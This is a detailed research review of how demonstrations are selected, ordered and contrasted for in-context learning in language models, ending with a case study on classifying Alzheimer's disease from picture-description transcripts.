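| Dataset | Random | TopK | CEIL | Set-BSR | TopicK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 63.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| SciQ | 92.0 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 72.8 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 46.4 | 66.3 | 67.0 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
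| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 59.2 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| Law | 93.6 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.6 |

The five methods rank in the same order on every dataset. Choosing similar examples instead of random ones added 20 points on MNLI and 9 on MedMCQA. CEIL added at most 1.1 points to that, and Set-BSR between 1.0 and 1.9. TopicK's further gain is harder to attribute to variety, because the method also favours topics on which the model is weak.

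On SciQ, similar examples did better than random ones in the study by Kweon and colleagues but worse in the experiments by Xiao, Zhao and Huang. Kweon and colleagues had an instruction-tuned model choose between options, while the other study had a base model read a passage and write the exact answer. On CommonsenseQA, both studies found an advantage for similar examples, contrary to the small test with GPT-3.5. The best way to choose examples therefore depends on more than the dataset, and a result from one prompt format may not hold for another.

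In *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, Lee, Lin and Diao (2026) found that nearest neighbours worked best when the right answer was a matter of taste, as in rating the attractiveness of a face. For factual ratings, such as estimating a person's age, they were often redundant and failed to show the full range of possible answers. If every retrieved face belongs to someone of about 30, for example, the prompt gives the model little help in judging the age of someone who is 20 or 60.

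For the factual tasks, Lee and colleagues got better results by training a program to choose demonstrations one at a time, rewarding each choice by how much it reduced the model's error. The program learned to balance similarity with diversity, but because it was trained directly to reduce error, its success does not show that diversity alone would have been enough.

Measurements inside a model also suggest that both similarity and diversity matter. In *Affinity and Diversity*, Kato, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B random demonstrations from ten classification datasets and examined the attention head that attended most to the correct labels. Accuracy tended to be higher when the demonstrations' vectors in that head were close to the query's vector. Accuracy was also related to how widely the demonstrations' vectors were spread, but Kato and colleagues measured this by fitting a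 curve that can rise or fall, so a good fit does not show that more spread is better. Retrieval methods increased the demonstrations' closeness to the query more clearly than they increased their variety.

In that study, the scores of different retrieval methods sometimes disagreed and were in some cases negatively correlated. "Similar" can mean sharing rare words, being about the same subject, or needing the same kind of answer, so a poor result for similarity retrieval may only mean that the encoder measured the wrong kind of similarity.

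### Similar questions with different solutions

This problem is especially clear in mathematics, where two questions about triangles can need different methods. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations with worked solutions. They compared using the questions most similar to the query as demonstrations with using the least similar ones, and averaged the results over five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

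The most similar demonstrations consistently did better on Banking77, but on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories they did worse than both the least similar ones and a set chosen without regard to the query. Chung and colleagues explain that bank questions with similar wording usually have the same label, whereas similar mathematical questions may have incompatible solutions.

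One experiment tested whether models use the worked solutions at all by replacing every solution with the one from the first demonstration, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged. With 16 geometry demonstrations, this made almost no difference. With 128, accuracy fell from 67.0 to 65.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 73.1 to 70.6 percent for Qwen3-14B, so the correct solutions seem to have helped. But even with the wrong solutions, going from 16 to 128 demonstrations raised accuracy by 8 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.5 points for Qwen3-14B. Much of the benefit of a longer prompt therefore came from something other than correct solutions.

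Both are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Such models generally improved as Chung and colleagues added worked solutions, while other models' results were unstable and often got worse. The models also tended to do better with solutions they had written themselves, even ones with wrong final answers, than with the dataset's own. A demonstration's value thus depends partly on how well the model can follow it, which comparing questions cannot measure.

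On classification tasks, the order of demonstrations matters less as prompts get longer, but on these reasoning tasks it mattered more. Chung and colleagues treated a list of demonstrations as a path through embedding space and measured how sharply the path turned at each one. Across three mathematical tasks, accuracy tended to be lower when the path turned more in total (a correlation of −0.55).

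They then arranged the demonstrations so that consecutive ones were close together and the turns were gentle. This raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75.4 to 80.8 percent with 64 geometry demonstrations, but only from 75.8 to 76.0 percent with 128. For comparison, they also made orderings that kept consecutive demonstrations close but turned sharply. The smoother ordering was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.7 points. But the sharply turning order was still more accurate than the original one in three of the four geometry tests with Qwen3-14B, so keeping related demonstrations together probably accounts for some of the gain.

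### Choosing by usefulness

Similarity and diversity are both proxies for whether a demonstration will help with the query. Two recent studies tried to estimate this more directly.

In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) chose demonstrations using decision models, which give a probability for each of a fixed set of options. For every query, they retrieved the 20 nearest examples and asked a decision model whether each would help classify the query. They put the examples with the highest probability of "yes" in the prompt. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy over five classification datasets. The decision model had four billion weights.

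| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 68.9 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Judged most useful | 72.5 | 76.9 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 |

Both curves level off at about four demonstrations, with a gap of more than six points between them. Adding more nearest neighbours did not close this gap, so better selection raised the plateau for this model.

The gain could also come from the decision model passing the answer to the smaller model that does the task. The decision model is more than twice the size of the task model and is given each candidate's label, so it may predict the query's answer and then favour candidates with that label. Accuracy would then rise even if the smaller model had learned nothing more about the task. Comparing the chosen labels with the decision model's own predictions would help to test this.

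Song and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate the decision model's judgements, and its advantage over nearest neighbours was smaller for stronger models. With four demonstrations, it raised average accuracy by 4.2 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.0 for Qwen3-8B, 1.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1.0 for Qwen3.8-Flash.

In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how useful each demonstration was to a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Each demonstration was a recording of the task. For each task, they ran the robot with 60 random sets of five recordings and estimated how much each recording contributed to success. They then tested different sets from new starting positions.

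Over 19 tasks, the five most useful recordings led to success in 66.4 percent of attempts, compared with 55.7 percent for the five most similar and 55.5 percent for five random ones. Selecting by similarity worked well for finding recordings of the right task when the scenes looked different, but it did not identify the helpful ones within a task or separate two tasks that took place in the same scene. Measuring usefulness took 600 trial runs per task, but testing ten random sets and keeping the best gave about two thirds of the gain with 100 runs.

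### Whether diversity raises the plateau

Similarity retrieval is the safest choice for tasks like Banking77, where inputs that look alike usually have the same label. Combining similarity and diversity has the strongest support on GeoQuery, where an answer combines parts that may not appear together in any one example. Random selection can do as well as either when demonstrations mainly serve to show the form of the answer, or when similar examples distract the model.

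It is less clear whether diversity changes the highest accuracy a model can reach. On GeoQuery, Llama reached 71.1 percent accuracy with four TopK-Div demonstrations, about the same as the 72.0 percent it reached with eight TopK demonstrations. With eight TopK-Div demonstrations, it reached 78.7 percent. Accuracy was still rising with both methods, so these results do not show where either would level off.

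However, TopK-Div's lead over TopK had already started to narrow between four and eight demonstrations. It fell from 8.4 to 6.6 points with Llama, from 9.3 to 5.3 with Gemma and from 11.3 to 7.4 with Mistral. This is expected if TopK-Div's only advantage is that it covers the query's parts with fewer demonstrations. Xiao, Zhao and Huang expect TopK's choices to become more redundant as k grows, which would help to preserve the lead, but a larger set of similar examples is also more likely to include a missing part.

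Bertsch and colleagues also found that the performance gap between retrieved and random demonstrations narrows in very long prompts. When the prompt holds the entire pool, every selection rule picks the same examples, and only their order can differ. If extra demonstrations do no harm, diversity can therefore only reduce the number of demonstrations needed to reach the plateau.

Adding demonstrations sometimes lowers performance. On seven robot tasks, Li and colleagues compared the five most useful recordings with the full set of 20. Over two rounds of tests, the smaller set's success rate was 7 points higher. In a separate comparison, the advantage of choosing recordings by usefulness rather than similarity almost disappeared when the chosen set grew to ten, half of the pool. Choosing carefully can therefore raise the best achievable result when some examples mislead the model, but Li and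 colleagues chose by measured usefulness and did not select for variety.

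## What contrast between demonstrations adds

Diversity measures how much demonstrations differ, while contrast depends on where they differ. An experimenter creates contrast by putting two things side by side so that one particular difference stands out. Researchers use "contrast" for at least four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Small example | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels present | "A warm, funny film" → positive; "A loud, empty film" → negative | answering "positive" every time |
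| Matched pair (near-identical inputs, different labels) | "Long but never dull" → positive; "Long and often dull" → negative | judging a film by its length |
| Near and far examples | For the query "Where is the bus stop?": "Where is the station?" → "Où est la gare ?"; "I like cheese" → "J'aime le fromage" | copying from a demonstration whose input does not match |
| Right and wrong answers | List the cities in "from Rome to Oslo". Wrong: Rome. Right: Rome, Oslo | stopping after the first city |

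Near and far examples rule out careless copying mainly during training, when a model that copies the sentence about cheese gets a high loss and has its weights adjusted. In an ordinary prompt, the model gets no such correction, so the far example only shows it another kind of input.

When both labels are present, the rule determines which label is more informative. Suppose a critic recommends only films that are both short and funny. A recommended film that is short, funny and old shows that the critic does not insist on new films, while a rejected film does not show which condition it failed. If the critic instead recommends any film that is short or funny, rejected films are more informative, because each one fails both conditions. In the hidden-rule experiments of *Beyond Prediction*, Liu and colleagues used both types of rule and gave the models equal numbers of each label.

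### Why a diverse set may lack contrast

Favourable reviews of a comedy, a war film, a cartoon and a documentary are diverse, but they all have the same label. Adding unfavourable reviews may still not show what determines the label. Suppose each input has four features, written as 1 or 0, and one of them determines the label. The demonstrations (1, 1, 0, 0) → A and (0, 0, 1, 1) → B differ in every feature, so their diversity (1 minus their cosine similarity) is 1, but any of the four features could explain the labels. The demonstrations (1, 1, 1, 0) → A and (1, 1, 1, 1) → B have a diversity of 0.13, but only the fourth feature can explain their labels. A method that selects demonstrations for diversity would tend to pass over the second pair.

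Matched pairs are easy to build when the experimenter controls every feature. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tests models on rules hidden in text games, includes pairs that change one attribute and keep the other fixed. If "ranger" appears only with "berserker" and the result is "large, crimson", the ranger could account for either the size or the colour. A second example that gives the ranger a different partner shows which of the two it accounts for.

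Differences between demonstrations are harder to control in ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models rewrite a text with the smallest edit that would reverse its label. For example, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Used as demonstrations, these sentences would show that the label does not depend on the opening words. But they would not show which of the three descriptions matters, because all three change at once.

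Contrastive training of a retriever is different from these arrangements, despite the similar name. In *Take One Step at a Time to Know Incremental Utility of Demonstration*, Hashimoto, Raman and Bendersky (2023) trained a model to rank retrieved examples by how much each would help with a query. They call a training item contrastive if its ten candidate demonstrations include some that improve the language model's result and some that make it worse. Such items help the ranking model tell good candidates from bad ones, but the demonstrations it selects for a prompt may still all have the same label.

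Hashimoto and colleagues also tried drawing the ranking model's training candidates equally from each class. With their standard measure of usefulness, this raised the final score on a test of sarcasm in Arabic by 0.4 to 1.6 points. This method balances the ranking model's training data but not necessarily the prompt.

### Demonstrations that all carry one label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested what happens when a prompt has no label contrast. In the main task, models read a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and answered "dog" or "cat". Each prompt had eight demonstrations. In one condition, all eight had the same label and the correct answer to the query was the other label. In the comparison condition, the labels were balanced. The table gives accuracy in percent.

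| Model | One label | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0 | 53 |
| Pythia-1B | 0 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 86 |

Liu tested six models on the animal task and three of them on all four tasks, which also included sentiment, temperature and size. With one label, the accuracy of those three models stayed below 15 percent. Liu summarises the result more broadly, as accuracy of 12 percent or less across six models and four tasks.

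These figures count only queries whose answer is the missing label. A model that always answered "cat" would score 0 percent on those queries and 100 percent on descriptions of cats. Even with balanced labels, the three smallest models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so their drop to zero shows a strong preference for the label in the prompt rather than the loss of an ability.

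One correction method estimates this preference with a query that has no content, then adjusts the model's probabilities to remove it. The correction raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the animal task from 0 to 60 percent. Liu attributes the remaining 40 points to something other than the preference. But Pythia-1B scored only 56 percent with balanced labels in the main comparison, so the preference may explain nearly all of the accuracy lost with unbalanced labels.

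Adding more demonstrations with the same label did not help. With 16 of them, Pythia-1B still scored 0 percent, compared with 65 percent when the labels were balanced. Accuracy would therefore stay flat if an experimenter kept adding "cat" demonstrations, but a single "dog" demonstration might change that. With seven "cat" demonstrations and one "dog", Qwen3-8B was right 42 percent of the time.

The animal task has only two classes, so removing label contrast also makes the labels as unbalanced as possible, and the task cannot separate the two effects. A version with four animals comes closer to separating them. Three models scored between 78 and 92 percent when all four labels were present, and 0 percent when every demonstration had the same wrong label. When the prompt contained three labels but not "dog", accuracy on dogs was 1 percent for Pythia-1B, 44 percent for Llama-3.2-1B and 46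 percent for Qwen3-8B. Having several labels in the prompt was not enough without the correct one.

That result is also evidence against Liu's broader claim that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers. Qwen3-8B gave "dog" a probability of 0.41 although no demonstration used it. The claim fits Pythia-1B much better.

All six models are base models, without instruction tuning, and the largest has eight billion weights. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the normal chat format reduced the gap between balanced and same-label prompts to 18 points. Current systems may be much less vulnerable.

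A prompt with a single demonstration has no label contrast, so the choice of label may matter more. In the natural language inference experiments by Dikaios and colleagues, the best single demonstration had the label "entailment" for 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. But their significance tests gave mixed results, so this pattern may not hold generally.

### Whether fixation contradicts the Bayesian account

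On the Bayesian account, demonstrations are evidence about which task the prompt contains. Liu argues that fixation is inconsistent with this account, but the main result is consistent with it. The rule "always answer cat" fits eight "cat" demonstrations perfectly, and Liu accepts that they are strong evidence for a task with a constant answer.

Liu's argument depends more on a test in which the demonstrations were labeled with the nonsense words "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Liu reasons that no coherent task would produce such labels, so a Bayesian model should learn little from them and go back to answering "dog" or "cat". Instead, four models together gave these five words 42 to 67 percent of the probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2 percent.

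This reasoning assumes that the model assigns no probability to tasks with arbitrary labels. If it assigns them some, Bayes' rule favours them, because a task whose answers are animal names would almost never produce eight nonsense words in a row. "Dog" should then be very unlikely. The result is therefore evidence only against a version of the account in which every possible task has meaningful labels.

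Liu also read predictions from the inner layers of Llama-3.2-1B. With same-label demonstrations, layers 9 to 11 favoured the right animal almost every time, but later layers replaced it with the label from the prompt. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would work out the right answer and then discard it. But the Bayesian account concerns the final probabilities, not the steps that lead to them. A model that labels dogs "foo" might also identify the dog first and then output the label.

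The effect of demonstration order is better evidence for Liu's conclusion. Placing one correct demonstration after seven misleading ones raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, but placing it first had no effect. The simplest Bayesian account, in which order does not matter, does not predict this difference.

Every query in this test had the same correct label as the last demonstration, so the model could have scored 100 percent by repeating that label, without classifying animals. Liu recommends ending prompts with one correctly labelled demonstration that differs from the others. Testing this on queries from both classes would show whether it removes the bias or only reverses it.

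### Demonstrations from the query's own class

Liu made the shared label wrong for every query. Long, Wu and colleagues had also tested a correct shared label in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024), using four instruction-tuned models from 2023, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For nine classification datasets, they took five demonstrations from the query's true class, from other classes or from all classes. In each case, they chose the demonstrations at random or retrieved those most similar to the query.

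Retrieving demonstrations from the query's true class or from all classes gave the highest average accuracy. Retrieving them only from other classes did worse than choosing at random from all classes. The demonstrations from other classes were correctly labeled, but the more closely one resembled the query, the more its label seems to have misled the models.

Retrieving demonstrations from the query's true class requires knowing the answer in advance, so it can't be used in practice. Every demonstration carries the correct label, and a model could score 100 percent by repeating it without reading the query. The gain therefore shows that models copy labels from similar demonstrations, not that same-label demonstrations teach them to classify.

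Some models copied more than others. Long and colleagues separately measured how well the models chose between valid labels and how often their answers were valid. Mistral and Llama 2 chose between labels better when the random demonstrations came only from the true class than when they came from all classes. The two OpenAI models chose worse, even though the label on every demonstration was the correct answer.

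These comparisons don't isolate label contrast, because they change both the variety of labels and whether the right one is present. But models also gave fewer valid answers when all the demonstrations came from the true class. Those prompts all included the right label, so its absence cannot explain the drop. This result is better evidence that varied labels help a model learn which answers are allowed.

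### Demonstrations of the labels a model confuses

An experimenter can find out which labels a model assigns high probability without knowing the right answer. In *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) first gave each query to a model without demonstrations and noted its two most probable labels. They then retrieved examples similar to the query and kept only those with one of these two labels.

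For the query "Ok! I like making friends", for example, the two labels were "love" and "joy". Ordinary retrieval found four messages about friends, but only one had either label, and the model wrongly answered "joy". When all four demonstrations had one of the two labels, the model correctly answered "love".

Gao and colleagues then added two stricter filters. The first kept only examples that the model had misclassified without demonstrations. The second also required the model's wrong answer to be one of the query's two likely labels. The table gives average F1 in percent over three datasets, with four demonstrations, for the medium and large versions of Google's Flan-PaLM 2. The last column gives the average share of demonstrations that had the query's correct label, for the medium model only.

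| Selection | F1, medium | F1, large | Right label, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 45.6 | 54.6 | 31 |
| With one of the two likely labels | 47.2 | 55.6 | 46 |
| Also misclassified by the model | 48.2 | 55.6 | 44 |
| Wrong answer also one of the two | 49.8 | 56.2 | 44 |

The first filter raised the medium model's F1 by 1.6 points, but it also raised the share of demonstrations with the right label by half. Gao and colleagues attribute much of the method's success to this increase, since models tend to follow the labels of similar demonstrations. The gain is therefore not clear evidence that contrast helps. The filter also doesn't require both likely labels to appear, so some prompts may have contained no label contrast.

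Label copying is a less likely explanation for the gains from the stricter filters, which raised the medium model's F1 by another 2.6 points even though the share of right labels fell slightly. The demonstrations may have helped by showing cases where the model confuses the two labels. However, the large model gained only 0.6 points from these filters, and with eight demonstrations, the medium model scored slightly lower with the strictest filter than with the next strictest.

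The demonstrations were not matched pairs either. On a dataset of sexist texts with four classes, Gao and colleagues had to search the 16 examples most similar to the query to find four that passed the first filter, and more than 250 to find four that passed all of them. The stricter filters therefore selected examples less similar to the query. This makes the extra gain from those filters more striking, but it also means the experiment provides little evidence about near-identical inputs with different labels.

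The medium model scored 46.8 without demonstrations, higher than with ordinary retrieval. So more than a point of the method's apparent gain came from avoiding the harm caused by ordinary retrieval.

### Wrong answers beside right ones

*C-ICL* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) included a model's own mistakes in the prompt. The tasks were to find the names in a sentence and the relations between them, such as who works where. The models were versions of CodeLlama (2023) with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

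Most of the demonstrations Mo and colleagues used paired a sentence with its correct answer. The others contained a wrong answer from the model, a note that it was wrong, and the correct answer. In one, the model had found only one of the two places where a man taught. The researchers selected wrong answers that were nearly right, which worked better than choosing them at random.

The full method did better than correct demonstrations alone for all three models. In a smaller test with the 7-billion-weight model and 300 sentences, Mo and colleagues kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and replaced more and more of the correct ones with mistakes. Scores generally rose at first and then fluctuated. They suggest that too many mistakes make the prompt confusing, and the corrections also make it longer.

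It isn't clear that the wrong answers themselves helped. Each one came with a sentence the model had found hard and its correct answer, so removing the demonstration removes all three. A better comparison would keep the hard sentences and show only their correct answers. If the scores stayed the same, the gain would have come from choosing more useful sentences, not from the contrast between right and wrong answers.

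### Near and far examples during training

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tested the mixture of near and far examples in *Contrast Matters*. They fine-tuned models rather than keeping the weights fixed, and put up to five demonstrations before each training input. They wanted the models to use a closely related demonstration when there was one and still do well when there was none.

They compared random demonstrations, the most similar ones and a contrastive mixture. In their main setup, the mixture had these parts:

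| Share of training prompts | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 50% | chosen at random |
| 25% | the most similar to the training input |
| 25% | one chosen with a preference for similar examples, the rest at random |

In a tenth of the random and similar prompts, Malu and colleagues also replaced one demonstration with a paraphrase of the training input and paired it with that input's correct answer. The mixture therefore has contrast within some prompts and between prompts.

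They tested four models with one to eight billion weights on translation from English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian and Tamil, and on writing database queries and other structured commands. Models trained with random demonstrations gained little from a closely related demonstration, and when one was available they did worse than models fine-tuned without any demonstrations. Models trained with similar demonstrations used closely related ones well, but usually did worse than the other models when none were available. Models trained with the contrastive mixture did well in both cases.

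Malu and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing two ways a model can use a demonstration. It can compare the demonstration's input with the query and reuse the answer only if they match, or it can copy the answer without comparing. If every training prompt contains only similar demonstrations, copying without comparing often gives the right answer, so training does little to discourage it.

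In one test, Llama 3.2 1B had to translate into Tamil a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report. The version trained with similar demonstrations copied the translation from a demonstration about a fire at a prison in Iraq, though the two English sentences had little in common beyond the word "Iraq". The version trained on the mixture translated the query, but it translated the study group as journalists.

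To measure this tendency, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the query in the prompt and shuffled the answers so that each input had a wrong one. A model that relies on similarity should give the answer now paired with the paraphrase, while a model that copies indiscriminately might give any of the other answers. Models trained with similar demonstrations scored higher for indiscriminate copying than the other two groups. The measure is imperfect because the query's right answer is among the shuffled ones, so a model that translates correctly without using the prompt also scores somewhat for copying.

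The experiments don't show that near and far examples have to appear in the same prompt. Malu and colleagues also trained on a mixture of entirely random and entirely similar prompts. This simpler mixture did as well as the contrastive one when the test prompt had no very close match, and worse when it had one. The contrastive mixture's advantage came from its paraphrases, which the simpler mixture lacked. When the researchers removed the paraphrases, the two mixtures did equally well.

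Malu and colleagues suggest that retrieved examples already vary in how similar they are to the training input, so the simpler mixture may have contained some contrast within its prompts. That would explain the tie but also mean the comparison was a weak test. The clearer result is that training needs prompts with different levels of similarity. Models did worse on very close matches when trained without paraphrases, and worse on moderately close ones when trained without naturally similar examples.

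Paraphrases alone did not produce the benefit. When Malu and colleagues added them to the pool and always chose the most similar examples, every training prompt contained a near-copy of its input with the right answer. The model then did well when the prompt included a close match but much worse when it didn't, presumably because training had rarely required it to translate.

The study did not include classification tasks, and its models were trained on thousands of prompts. It therefore does not show that adding an unrelated example to an ordinary prompt helps a model whose weights stay fixed.

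### Separating contrast from balance and diversity

The studies above don't show what matched pairs would add to an ordinary prompt. A direct test could compare prompts with eight demonstrations each, four for each of two labels. One prompt would contain four matched pairs, and another would contain four pairs of close paraphrases, with the same label within each pair. Both would repeat each label four times, which matters because Gao and Gao found that repetition alone makes a model attend more to labels. The two prompts could also have about the same diversity, so a difference in accuracy would be evidence that contrast itself has an effect.

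The third prompt would contain eight unrelated inputs. Comparing it with the matched pairs would show whether contrast helps more than the variety it replaces. The result could depend on the task. The model may gain little from seeing the boundary between classes that are easy to tell apart, but a subtle difference may be hard to detect unless the inputs are otherwise the same.

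## Detecting Alzheimer's disease from descriptions of one picture

In the Cookie Theft task, a person looks at a drawing of a kitchen and describes everything they see. The drawing shows a boy on a tipping stool reaching for a cookie jar and a woman washing dishes while the sink overflows. It comes from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination, a clinical test of language. A model is given a transcript of the description and has to classify the speaker as having Alzheimer's disease or as a healthy control.

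Patients may use vaguer words, leave out parts of the scene or repeat themselves, but some healthy people do too. The task therefore seems to require learning a new distinction rather than just a new name for a familiar one.

Su and colleagues used transcripts from DementiaBank, an archive open only to approved researchers. They took all their demonstrations from the ADReSS training set and tested on the other three sets.

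| Dataset | Transcripts | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSS, training | 108 | 54 | 54 |
| ADReSS, test | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Lu | 42 | 27 | 15 |
| Pitt | 549 | 306 | 243 |

Su and colleagues swap the patient and control counts for Lu and Pitt, but their results fit only the counts above. For example, their recall of 92.59 percent on Lu corresponds to 25 of 27 patients, and no whole number of patients out of 15 gives that figure. Labeling every speaker a patient would give an accuracy of 50 percent on the ADReSS test set, 56 percent on Pitt and 64 percent on Lu.

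### The claim of early saturation

Su and colleagues attribute early saturation to both the lack of variety in the transcripts and the model's limited knowledge of the task. Such transcripts are scarce and private, so pre-training data will have included few of them.

They tested only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without demonstrations, it was between 56 and 58 percent accurate on all three test sets. On Lu and Pitt, this was no better than labeling everyone a patient. These results are consistent with limited knowledge of the task. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent as they added pairs of demonstrations, with one patient and one control in each pair.

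| Pairs | ADReSS, random | Lu, random | Pitt, random | Pitt, most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 55.7 | – |
| 1 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 71.0 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| 3 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 65.4 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 66.5 | 69.7 |

On Lu, accuracy was flat from the second pair. On ADReSS, it rose by 2.5 points between one pair and four, a difference of about one person. On Pitt, by far the largest set, the first pair brought most of the gain, but accuracy was still rising at four pairs, especially with similar demonstrations. By the 95 percent rule of Bertsch and colleagues, random demonstrations on Pitt would count as saturated at one pair, but only because the experiment stopped at four.

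Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, provide some support from other models. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and a Llama model with 405 billion weights, on transcripts from the same archive with 2 to 12 demonstrations. The larger models' performance levelled off after about six demonstrations.

### Retrieval by meaning and length

To make the demonstrations more varied, Su and colleagues retrieve one patient and one control under each of four criteria:

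- most similar to the query in meaning
- least similar in meaning
- closest in length
- furthest in length

This gives eight demonstrations. Similarity in meaning is measured by the cosine similarity between the model's final-layer vectors. The most similar patient and the most similar control both resemble the query, so they probably resemble each other and nearly form a matched pair. The least similar patient and control add examples far from the query. The set therefore combines several of the senses of contrast, although the transcripts in each pair differ in many ways besides the diagnosis.

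A second step changes the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each position in each layer. Every demonstration ends with an arrow followed by its label. For each of the eight, Su and colleagues retrieve eight more transcripts by the same criteria, place them before it in a separate prompt, and record the hidden state v at the arrow in every layer. They scale v to the usual length for that layer. In the main prompt, they then change the hidden state h at the same arrow to

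> h′ = h + γ × (v · h / |h|²) × h

The strength γ is 1 in the first eight and last eight layers and 0.2 in the sixteen between. The fraction is a single number, so this step changes the length of h but not its direction. The eight extra transcripts therefore affect the main prompt only through one number per layer. If v and h have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, h becomes 1.8 times as long when γ is 1 and 1.16 times as long when γ is 0.2.

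Llama models bring each vector to a standard length before every attention step, so changing only a vector's length doesn't affect the next step's input. The length likely matters later, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, and that addition changes the direction of a longer state less. The state therefore keeps more of what earlier layers computed.

The table gives accuracy in percent with eight demonstrations, averaged over ten runs.

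| Test set | Random | Most similar | Four criteria | Four criteria and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSS | 70.0 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 85.8 |
| Lu | 71.0 | 73.3 | 77.9 | 81.0 |
| Pitt | 66.5 | 69.7 | 75.9 | 79.4 |

Retrieval by the four criteria beat similarity retrieval by 4.5 to 6.3 points with the same number of demonstrations. Changing the demonstrations should have made no difference if the model could only identify a known task and eight demonstrations were already enough for that. Rescaling added another 3 to 9 points, but it had no significant effect when the demonstrations were chosen at random or by similarity alone, so it seems to help only when they are already good.

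Su and colleagues also list the errors in the two best runs of each method. On Pitt, the full method made 70 false alarms over the two runs, compared with 170 for random demonstrations, while the number of missed patients rose only from 144 to 152. If the model had only become less likely to diagnose Alzheimer's, it would have missed many more patients. However, the best run with random demonstrations scored 72.3 percent, which is too high to be one of ten runs with an average of 66.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so these counts may come from a different setup than the main results.

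### What could explain the gain from retrieval

Label contrast cannot explain the gain, because the random and similar demonstrations also came in pairs of one patient and one control. The effects of the four criteria are harder to separate, because Su and colleagues replaced the whole retrieval strategy with random or similarity-based selection and never removed one criterion at a time. The gain could come from the far examples, from the length criteria or only from the criteria combined.

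Length is a possible shortcut because healthy people tend to say more. *Delta-KNN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports average lengths in the ADReSS test set of 116 tokens for patients and 155 for controls, but lengths vary widely within each class. If they followed a bell curve with the same spread in both classes, the best cut-off would correctly classify only about 59 percent of the test transcripts and about 53 percent of the training transcripts. Length alone is therefore far from enough to reach 77 percent, but it could add a few points when combined with other clues.

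Choosing the transcripts furthest in length could draw attention to this clue. In the training set that Taherinezhad and colleagues used, control descriptions run from 21 to 523 words. All their test transcripts are shorter than 272 words, the midpoint of that range, so the control furthest in length is always the one with 523 words. Patient descriptions run from 22 to 189 words, so for a query of 120 words the model would see the shortest patient description alongside the longest control. The closest-in-length criterion works against this by selecting a patient and a control who said about the same amount. Testing the method without its two length criteria would show whether they matter.

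Taherinezhad and colleagues also compared ways of choosing demonstrations, always with equal numbers from each class. Transcripts closest to the average embedding of their class worked best, and the least similar ones generally did worst. This counts against the view that a lack of diversity limits accuracy, because transcripts near the average are typical of their class and stay the same for every query. The evidence isn't strong, since the final test had only 71 people. Dissimilar transcripts could also be useful alongside similar ones, even if they do badly alone.

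### Small test sets and a possible overlap

At 77 percent accuracy on 48 people, the sampling error is about 12 points either way. Li, Sun and Nakamura (2026), in *NarraSpace*, estimated a 95 percent interval of 69 to 92 percent for a classifier that correctly classified 39 of the same 48 people, or 81 percent. Comparing two methods on the same people is more precise, but similar demonstrations and the four criteria still differ by only three correctly classified people on ADReSS and two on Lu.

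Su and colleagues report that the full method's lead is statistically significant, but their tests compare ten runs on the same transcripts. The tests show that the lead would probably recur on these people's transcripts, but they don't show whether it would recur on other people's.

Pitt is a better test of the retrieval method because the 6.2-point gap there amounts to about 34 transcripts. If the 549 transcripts came from different people, sampling error would rarely produce a gap that large, even if the two methods made unrelated errors. But some people gave more than one description, so the effective sample is smaller.

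A more serious problem is that the training and test data seem to overlap, although Su and colleagues write that they do not. The training transcripts come from ADReSS, which is a subset of the Pitt corpus. *ADReasoner* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 552 Cookie Theft descriptions in the whole corpus. Removing the 108 ADReSS training transcripts would leave 444, but the test set has 549, so at least 105 test transcripts appear to be in the pool of demonstrations too.

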